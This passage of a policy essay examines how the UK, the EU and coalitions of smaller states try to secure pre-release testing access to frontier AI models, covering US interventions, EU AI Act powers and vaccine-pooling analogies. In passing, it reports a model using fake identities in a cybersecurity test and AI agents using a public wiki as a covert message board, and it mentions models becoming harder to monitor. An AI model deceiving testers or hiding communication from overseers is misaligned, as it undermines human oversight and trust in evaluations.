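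Only American organisations got the model. One of them, METR (2026), had access for ten working days before the release. METR examined how good the model was at AI research and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In July, the British testers had reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake identities in a cybersecurity test.

Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the institute out and did not link the decision to the July findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). American policy seems the more likely explanation, though Anthropic may have been avoiding an awkward tester. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the US government temporarily cut foreign users off from two earlier Anthropic models in June. In July, *The White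 House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners, including some abroad, access to Mythos 5.1.

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some people in Britain feared only Washington would review frontier models in future. But OpenAI was still cooperating with the British institute, which tested OpenAI's Astra model the same week the company released it.

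On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered the models released that week.

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said that the US went first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American agencies had presumably finished reviewing Astra before the British tested it.

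The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before OpenAI and Anthropic shared their models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This argument has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could do a lot of damage if it leaked, and every additional tester adds some risk.

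But even a short wait can use up most of the time before a release. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1, only half of Charnock and colleagues' minimum. If American agencies take those ten days, the British can start only after customers have begun using the model. By then the provider can no longer fix a fault before anyone exploits it, and it has much more to lose by withdrawing the model.

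The news reports describe a request, which the companies could in principle have refused. But the US government had already stopped Anthropic from serving foreign users once that year, and doing so again would have hurt a provider far more than the British institute could. That gave the White House leverage over the providers. Britain's institute had money and skilled testers, but neither gave Anthropic a strong enough reason to keep sharing its models.

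The White House reversed its decision within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), in The Straits Times, cites a Telegraph report that American companies could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the Trump administration. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

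Narayan confirmed the restored access on 12 October. Stan reports that Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg pressed him on whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also planned changes to a cybersecurity bill. As Butcher describes them, the changes would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, so the bill changes would not give the institute a right to see a model.

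American agencies also test models under agreements with the companies, and renegotiated those agreements in 2026, according to Axios. But the companies negotiate knowing that their own government can restrict their foreign sales if the talks go badly. To test a model, Britain needs the consent of both the provider and the American government, and either can withdraw it.

Reports of the reversal attribute it to British lobbying and mention no joint action by the Network or help from any other member. The other members also had something to lose, because users in Nairobi and Toronto are safer when the British institute finds a fault and the provider repairs it before release. But the members had no joint position on access to defend, and one of them was the government that had made the request.

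Britain therefore negotiated for itself. Its agreement undercut no one, so it was not a side deal. If another member's institute wants to test an American model before release, it still has to make its own arrangements with the provider and probably with the US government.

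## The European Union's fight for access to frontier models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from a provider, test its models and, in the worst case, take a model off the European market. Yet earlier that year, European officials had spent months trying to get access to Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos. The British institute had already tested it, even though Britain had no law that entitled it to test an American model.

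### What 27 states handed over to Brussels

The rules cover "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks and include all frontier models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must give certain information to the authorities and to firms that build on its model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. *Article 55* adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks" such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control. These providers must assess and reduce those risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

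Only the Commission can enforce these duties, though a national authority can ask it to act, according to the act's text as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). A provider that dislikes the AI Office therefore can't turn to a more lenient national regulator. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this with EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce, some of them inconsistently and with too few staff.

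Malta has a little over half a million people, so a provider could stop selling there and lose little revenue. When the Commission acts for Malta and the other members, it can threaten to close a market of about 450 million people. No member can undercut the others by promising a provider more lenient enforcement in return for a discount or a new data centre, because none of them has enforcement powers over models.

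The act describes the duties only broadly, so a Code of Practice explains how to fulfil them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and providers, academics and campaign groups commented on several versions before the final one appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral all signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign.

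Meta still has to obey the act. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information.

### The powers that began in August

The Commission has several powers of increasing severity.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main limits |
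|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers | The provider's business secrets stay confidential |
| Evaluation | Test a model or appoint experts to test it, with access to source code and weights | It must consult the member states' AI Board, and the access must suit the purpose of the test |
| Measures | Ask a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
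| Interim measures | Keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings | There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach |
| Fines | Take up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | The provider can respond first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine |

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows the same maximum fine for a provider that withholds access or gives misleading information as for one that breaks the rules themselves. *Article 93* also lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and take no further action.

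Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed 9 billion euros for Google's parent company, Alphabet. With one fine, the Commission can put nearly as much at risk as the seven customers did by holding out together in the earlier example. It can also put all of a provider's European sales at risk by closing the market.

The European Commission issued the detailed rules on access in July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for a model's weights, the machines that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. It can demand every level of access the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch the testers. As written, these powers at least match AL3, the deepest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. METR needed Anthropic's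 consent to get similar access.

The Commission also has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This applies to OpenAI's four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The rule makes sense, but it could exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

Experts who work for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential. So although the EU has secured access and a way to impose consequences, it still lacks the unrestricted reporting that oversight also requires. A bank that relies on a model might learn less from an official evaluation of it than from one of METR's redacted reports.

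The full powers begin only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### Complaints from firms and individuals

Small firms can also start the process. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to "downstream providers", firms that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model. Suppose a company in Tallinn builds a tool for sorting job applications and can't get the technical information that the model's provider must provide. It can fill in a complaint form in Estonian, explain which duty the provider has broken and attach whatever evidence it has.

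A company that complains to the Commission has to give its name. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but a provider that received pointed questions about one product might guess who had complained, and a firm that depends on the model could reasonably worry about that. The company also has little control over what happens after it complains, although the Commission must hear its views before dropping any formal proceedings that result.

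A second tool is open to any person or organisation, but it covers finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. A third is for whistleblowers who work with a provider. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that only the whistleblower tool allows anonymity.

These channels are quite well suited to pooling evidence. Forty firms that each see a small part of a problem could combine their evidence to show a pattern that none could prove alone. They would not have to withhold business from the provider, so they would lose little except time if the complaint failed. A ministry that only uses a model, without building a system on it, doesn't qualify as a downstream provider, but it could pass its evidence to a firm that does.

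### From Project Glasswing to ENISA's first tests

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations a preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, names Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among the early recipients.

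The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not among them. According to CEPS, it spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for a place. On 6 May the European Parliament held a hearing on the model's risks. Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the hearing that her office had talked to Anthropic but still had no access. That month, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA to get access to the model.

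On 11 May, Politico reported that OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a new model with hacking capabilities similar to those of Mythos. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company had also started contacting member states. The Commission's exclusive powers don't stop a government from accepting such an offer, so a provider could give individual states different terms. Around the same time, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office had its powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

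Anthropic changed its position over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, when it told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on what ENISA could use and for what purpose.

They had not finished when the US government intervened. In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of the model with stronger safeguards. Three days later the government cited an alleged jailbreak and ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched off both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 worldwide. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that even Anthropic employees outside the United States could not use them.

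The shutdown was not complete. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept their access to the earlier Mythos Preview, but ENISA was cut off. ENISA may have had little access to lose, since the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

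The US government had lifted its order the day before. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations. On 14 July Anthropic did send a member of its technical staff, Donny Greenberg, to a parliamentary hearing, but the committee had asked for its head of public policy. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak concluded that the company "doesn't care about Europe". Her colleague Dirk Gotink was more worried about Washington and said the transatlantic partnership might be less solid than Europeans had expected.

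On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency may use the model only for defence, and it did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. By then it was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of its release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that Anthropic took five months from its first announcement to give ENISA access.

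### Why did Anthropic agree?

Several events that might have changed Anthropic's mind happened in May, so their timing doesn't show which of them, if any, did. The Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement, and Anthropic declined to comment.

Politicians tried to influence Anthropic. Techzine, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that the company's offer to ENISA followed European lobbying. But the Parliament had no obvious way to punish Anthropic, which had turned down its invitation only weeks before making the offer.

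OpenAI's approach probably mattered more. It gave European officials another way to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, without the Commission having to threaten anyone. It also could have made OpenAI the preferred partner of governments that Anthropic wants as customers. Anthropic made its own offer about three weeks later.

The effect of the approaching legal powers is harder to judge. Anthropic might have wanted to settle the matter before August, when the Commission could have demanded access on its own terms. But the act's duties apply to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and Anthropic had kept Mythos off general sale, so its lawyers could have argued that the Commission had no right to examine the model. Sioli herself spoke in May of what Anthropic should do "if and when" it released Mythos to the public.

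The powers also took effect more than five weeks before the Commission confirmed the tests, which it credited to "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic, not a legal demand. The Next Web seems too generous in calling the tests one of the first clear examples of the system the AI Act was designed to create. Anthropic had invited a cybersecurity agency to use Mythos defensively, which is quite different from the AI Office evaluating the model's safety.

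ENISA might also have received the model without any campaign. Glasswing was growing anyway, and by the summer it had between 150 and 200 members, including NATO. The British institute had been one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos. Anthropic was evidently willing to share the model with some foreign public bodies, and it may have planned to give ENISA access later.

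Most likely, the pressure in May and OpenAI's offer moved ENISA up that list, and American restrictions and disagreements about terms then delayed its access. After June, Anthropic presumably could give Mythos 5 to a foreign agency only if the US government at least tolerated it. A firmer explanation would require seeing the correspondence between Anthropic, the Commission and the US government. The months of delay do show that a promise of access was unreliable while the provider's home state could overrule it.

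### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than that suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

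*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests with questions about safety and security, and about copyright and transparency. Most of the requests went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission didn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one, so the first formal step may have missed the two providers that worried officials most.

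On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company but would not say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires prompt reporting, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Italian MEP Brando Benifei had already complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

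On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was high time for providers "to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously spoken publicly of a recall in response to actual incidents.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. No single member state could have counted on a provider to answer such questions.

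By late November the Commission had publicly issued only questions and warnings, and had announced no fines or orders to remove a model from the market. Several civil society groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell then urged EU leaders to support full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check what providers claim about their own models. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI had said in July that the first three to six months, four of which have now passed, were likely to set the tone for years.

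### 36 people for the most advanced models

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating the models has 36 people. Soares puts the AI Office's safety team at 38, with another 34 people in regulation and compliance and 145 in the whole office. By either count, the team that has to evaluate the world's most advanced models is about the size of METR, but it has to deal with far more companies, about one per staff member if the August requests are a guide.

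A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office's enforcement and can alert it to a systemic risk, but the panel first met only around the time enforcement began, and its members have jobs elsewhere. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are helping to build a secure platform for testing models, due by the end of 2026.

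The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement and was one of the groups behind the November letter. Still, 36 people seem too few to examine several frontier models in depth while also reading the replies from 30 other companies. Touzet advises concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models.

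Member states have been slow to do their part. 高 reports, citing a European Parliament briefing, that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of the single contact point that the act requires. The delay alone does not show that the other 19 were free-riding on Brussels.

That is only partly true. National authorities mostly deal with AI systems, such as hiring tools, and could not have enforced the rules on frontier models even if every state had named its authority on time. A state also cannot save money by leaving oversight of frontier models to others, because all 27 pay into the EU budget. Compulsory contributions are Olson's remedy for free-riding. They ensure that every state pays, but the states still decide together how much to spend, and they can all find it convenient to keep the AI Office small.

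Lending staff would be a fairly cheap way to help. If each state sent two specialists, the 36-person unit would grow to 90. Small states might gain the most, because their specialists would return with experience in testing frontier models that they could hardly get elsewhere. But people with those skills are scarce, and each government may prefer to keep its own.

A state without a working authority also loses some influence, because national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a provider. These authorities hear from local firms and citizens about problems that officials in Brussels might miss. Without that information, the AI Office would rely more on what providers report about themselves.

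### Would Europe really shut a model out?

People who expect the act to work point to the size of the market. Sioli told the Parliament that Anthropic would have to accept her office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU. Most of the large providers signed the Code of Practice a year before anyone could fine them for breaking the rules, which suggests they took the coming powers seriously. The Commission can now legally require access that a provider could refuse to give Britain.

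Christoph finds some encouragement in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Within months of its main duties taking effect in 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The small fines in Ostrom's irrigation communities had a similar effect.

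CEPS is much less confident. It writes that an EU which must ask permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure isn't shaping the AI industry "but queuing for it", and that the US can close the queue overnight. The June shutdown also showed Europeans what it is like to lose a model they had started to use. If the Commission recalled a widely used model, it would deliberately impose the same loss on European businesses. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises software developers to make sure they can switch models.

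Fines also carry a political risk for the EU. When the Commission announced an 890 million euro fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". An AI provider facing a fine could hope for the same support. European leaders think Trump's losses in November's midterm elections may make the US government easier to deal with, but he will still be president when the AI Office makes its first big decisions.

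The threat of a fine is therefore more believable than the threat of a recall. A fine doesn't deprive users of the model, though it risks American retaliation. As a middle course, the Commission can use its interim powers to keep a new model off the market before anyone in Europe depends on it, much as Google rejected Entrust's new certificates. But the AI Office would have to spot a serious problem very early, which again raises the question of whether it has enough staff.

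None of this works well against a model that anyone can download. CEPS notes that Italy banned the Chinese app DeepSeek within 72 hours of opening its inquiry, but the model's weights stayed freely available online. The Commission has more leverage over a closed model like Mythos, because its provider has to keep serving it and wants to be paid.

Even then, the provider may receive contradictory orders. Suppose the US government again forbids Anthropic to let foreigners use a model, and the Commission demands access to the same model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses "intentionally or negligently", but Anthropic would say that its own government had left it no choice. Banning the model from Europe would have no further effect, because the American order would already keep Europeans from using it, but criminals who stole the model could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

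## Smaller states bargaining together over frontier AI

Outside the EU, few groups of countries have a shared authority that can fine a provider or close a large market to it. Countries without one have to bargain together to get better terms than each could get alone. Governments in the Americas have done this with vaccine makers for more than four decades, through a fund run by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the region's public health agency.

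### How the Americas buy vaccines together

Members of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) created the Revolving Fund in 1977, and about 40 countries and territories now buy vaccines through it. Each year their health ministries tell PAHO how many doses they expect to need. PAHO adds up the forecasts, invites bids from vaccine makers and places the orders. It pays the makers from the shared fund, and each country repays the money within 60 days of receiving its vaccines. PAHO adds a small percentage to every order to increase the fund. Free-riding is hardly a problem, because each dose goes only to the country that ordered it, whereas the benefits of an audit also reach countries that didn't help pay for it.

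Every member pays the same price for the same product, however many doses it orders. The contracts also contain a lowest-price clause, which requires a maker that sells the vaccine for less to anyone else to lower the fund's price as well.

In 2015 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières compared the prices countries paid for a pneumococcal vaccine. Countries buying through the pooled purchasing fund paid about 16 dollars a dose, while Morocco and Tunisia, which bought on their own, paid more than 60. Pooling probably explains much of that gap, though makers also charge each country what they think it can afford. Gavi, which uses donors' money to buy vaccines for the world's poorest countries, paid about 3 dollars.

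PAHO's lowest-price clause protected its members from paying more than other buyers, but it caused a dispute over Gavi's low price. A maker that gave Gavi a discount would owe the same discount to every PAHO member, including fairly rich ones such as Chile, so it might refuse to give Gavi the discount. That could have made vaccines more expensive for countries poorer than most PAHO members. PAHO eventually allowed exceptions for several newer vaccines.

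Members don't have to buy everything through the fund. Brazil makes many of its own vaccines and has used the size of its market to get technology from foreign companies. When a big buyer gets its vaccines outside the fund, the others have a smaller order to bargain with. Governments are most tempted to do this in a shortage, and it's hard to blame them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chile signed its own contracts with Pfizer and the Chinese company Sinovac, and vaccinated its people much faster than most of its neighbours.

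Vaccine makers accept the terms of PAHO's fund because they get large, predictable orders and reliable payment from a single negotiation. For older vaccines, PAHO can also choose among several makers.

The fund normally buys only vaccines that the World Health Organization has assessed, and those assessments include factory inspections. A maker that turned the inspectors away could lose orders from most of a continent. Small countries that could never inspect a foreign factory themselves therefore benefit from expert inspections that makers have a reason to allow. A group of AI buyers could copy this by refusing to buy any model that an agreed evaluator had not examined.

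### The September call and what followed

In September 2026, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb gathered support for a joint statement on AI. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in."

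Stubb's office published the text on 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), and the Dutch government released it the next day. News reports differed on the number of countries. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) gives 20, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 plus the European Commission. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), reports 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission.

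Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Half of the 20 have fewer than ten million people.

The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
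- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch. BNN Bloomberg reports that Washington was rejecting any push to regulate AI. France's absence is more surprising, because President Emmanuel Macron had been discussing AI regulation with Carney around the same time. British prime minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

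The Call, like the evaluators' open letter three days earlier, set out no consequence for a company that ignored it. The leaders spoke of mandatory testing, but none promised to keep an untested model out of their country.

A smaller group went further on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. France, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone joined five countries that had signed the September Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other 15 countries behind the Call, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, are not listed. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta.

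Getting the companies to sign seems to have required softer language. In September the leaders wanted mandatory testing and sufficient access. In Paris the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", consistent with their existing practices. A provider can probably satisfy that with the access it already gives.

Other promises are firmer. The developers committed to having ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. A country with no evaluators of its own could then at least compare other people's results. The signatories agreed mainly to strengthen existing arrangements for reporting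 incidents to each other and to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

Neither text contains a budget, a deadline or a penalty. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

Three days later Norway and Britain signed a statement of intent. According to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), AI Norway, a Norwegian government centre, will seek closer cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute on testing models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers computing power, defence and international governance. The statement isn't binding, but the two governments plan a more specific memorandum. Working with Britain could improve Norway's testing skills fairly cheaply, though Britain's access to American models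 still depends on the US government.

Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits for AI. On 18 November he was still calling the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

### What could a coalition threaten?

"Middle powers" are countries that can't match the United States or China in AI but have useful economic or technical strengths. Researchers have suggested several ways for them to get more than promises. Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, advises them to bargain as importers of AI and to use their control of scarce inputs. Brookings, another American think tank, has published a proposal for joint procurement in regulated sectors, and Chatham House, a British think tank, has published one for joint cyber defence.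 The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, has suggested a shared frontier model. Another proposal is a treaty with trade restrictions that would take effect once its members made up 20% of the world's GDP and population.

The table sets out how each strategy might work and where it might break.

| Strategy | Threat | Cost to members | When a member gains by leaving |
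|---|---|---|---|
| Importing together | Take contracts and data-centre sites elsewhere | Weaker models, or a delay | A provider offers it earlier or more secure access |
| Controlling scarce inputs | Withhold equipment or materials for making chips | Lost exports and possible American retaliation | An exemption from retaliation is worth more than its share of the group's gains |
| Joint procurement in regulated sectors | Keep a model out of, say, public hospitals | Slower adoption and the work of agreeing common rules | It can approve the model sooner by itself |
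| Joint cyber defence | Almost none; members reduce the damage from attacks | Staff, money and sharing details of their own weaknesses | A provider gives it a stronger model on condition that it keeps the findings to itself |
| A shared frontier model | Stop depending on American models | Hundreds of billions of dollars | An American offer is worth more than staying in the project |
| A treaty with trade restrictions | Restrict trade | Higher prices and lost exports | Trade lost through the treaty is worth more than the protection it brings |

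According to Leicht, a country that imports AI runs the risk that a provider will raise its prices, divert scarce computing power to other uses, or cut the country off altogether. Countries cannot stockpile the use of an AI model as they can vaccines, because the model needs computing power every time somebody asks it a question. Leicht recommends contracts with several providers, and national systems that let users switch between models.

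Scarce computing power also makes it harder for a buyers' coalition to hold out. In the earlier examples, a provider lost the profit from every customer that left. But a provider with too few chips to serve everyone can sell that capacity to somebody else, perhaps within days. The coalition therefore has the least leverage when capacity is scarce, which is also when its members are most worried about getting any. Leicht mentions joint negotiation only in passing and doesn't explain how a coalition would divide a limited supply. Without a rule for that, its members would soon be competing with each other for capacity.

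Some countries have more leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, while Japanese firms make essential chemicals and South Korean firms make much of the memory. In principle, the Netherlands could threaten the AI industry on its own. But it would bear all the lost sales and American anger, while Latvia and Kenya benefited without contributing. This is Olson and Zeckhauser's problem of large allies carrying a disproportionate share of the burden. Other members would have to compensate the Netherlands, which would require a bigger common fund than anyone has yet proposed for oversight.

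The threat would also work slowly and hit the wrong companies first. Existing chips would keep running, so a ban on new machines might take years to hurt an AI provider, but it would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea much sooner. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to retaliate.

Joint procurement in regulated sectors is a more modest plan and the closest to both the vaccine fund and the European banks' audits. Suppose twenty health ministries refused to use any model in their hospitals until an agreed evaluator had examined it. A provider would have to satisfy one evaluator instead of twenty, so it might even welcome this, as the cloud companies seem to have done. The ministries could wait longer than most customers, at least where doctors don't yet depend on the models. As with other public buyers, the rule would work best if each country put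 it into law.

Countries can start joint cyber defence without a provider's permission. They can warn each other about attacks, share repairs and lend specialists to members that need help. This wouldn't make a provider change anything. It also works better with the strongest models for finding software flaws, which the providers control, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait five months for one.

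### A coalition model for 500 billion dollars

The US government's suspension of foreign access in June 2026 led some people to take the most expensive idea more seriously, which is for a coalition to build its own frontier model. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that this would cost roughly 500 billion dollars over four years. Of this, 275 to 300 billion would pay for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Buying the useful parts of existing companies such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere might cost another 25 billion. Leicht warns that the chip and data-centre estimates could be far off.

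The most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. $125 billion a year would be about half a percent of their combined economic output, which they could afford if they wanted it enough. Leicht would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that any of the three would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for their security.

Leicht expects Washington to try to split the coalition by offering data centres and an exemption from export controls to one member. Members can counter this by committing most of their money, staff and infrastructure early, in a form they can't take back.

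Paying early could make a country less likely to leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's share of the cost is 40 billion dollars and it expects the finished project to be worth 60 billion to it. Before it has paid anything, staying in is worth 20 billion, so an American offer worth 25 billion is enough to make it leave. If it has already paid 30 billion that it can't recover, it has only 10 billion left to pay, so staying in is worth 50 billion and the American offer would have to be worth more than that. But a cautious finance minister will not want to pay 30 billion into a project that another member's departure might ruin.

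A working model of its own would give the coalition an alternative if American providers refused its terms, and even a model slightly behind the best might be enough. But the members would then own a provider, and someone would have to oversee it. Leicht proposes that each government appoint a senior official to keep in touch with the project. Those officials would be convinced supporters whose job included keeping it on track, so they could hardly audit it independently.

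Leicht says readers can take the essay as a plan or as proof that the plan would never work. He still prefers that smaller states build up bargaining power and make access deals with the United States.

### Waiting for 20% of the world

The proposed treaty addresses a different problem, which is that no country wants to be the first to restrict trade. A country that signs doesn't have to restrict trade until enough others have joined. This is like the forty organisations' all-or-nothing agreement, except that the treaty can take effect without every country joining.

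The population requirement would be harder to meet than the economic one. By a rough count, the 20 countries behind the September call produce about 15% of world GDP but have only 6% of the world's people. With the rest of the EU, they would pass 20% of GDP and reach about 9% of the population. Adding the other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would raise their population share to nearly 18%, and adding Nigeria as well would meet the requirement. Adding India instead of Nigeria and the other ASEAN members would also be enough.

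Poorer countries with large populations would therefore have a real say in whether the treaty took effect, and would be the obvious targets for side deals. If the treaty needed one more large country, Washington could offer Nigeria or Indonesia cheap access to AI in return for staying out. This would probably cost much less than winning back Germany.

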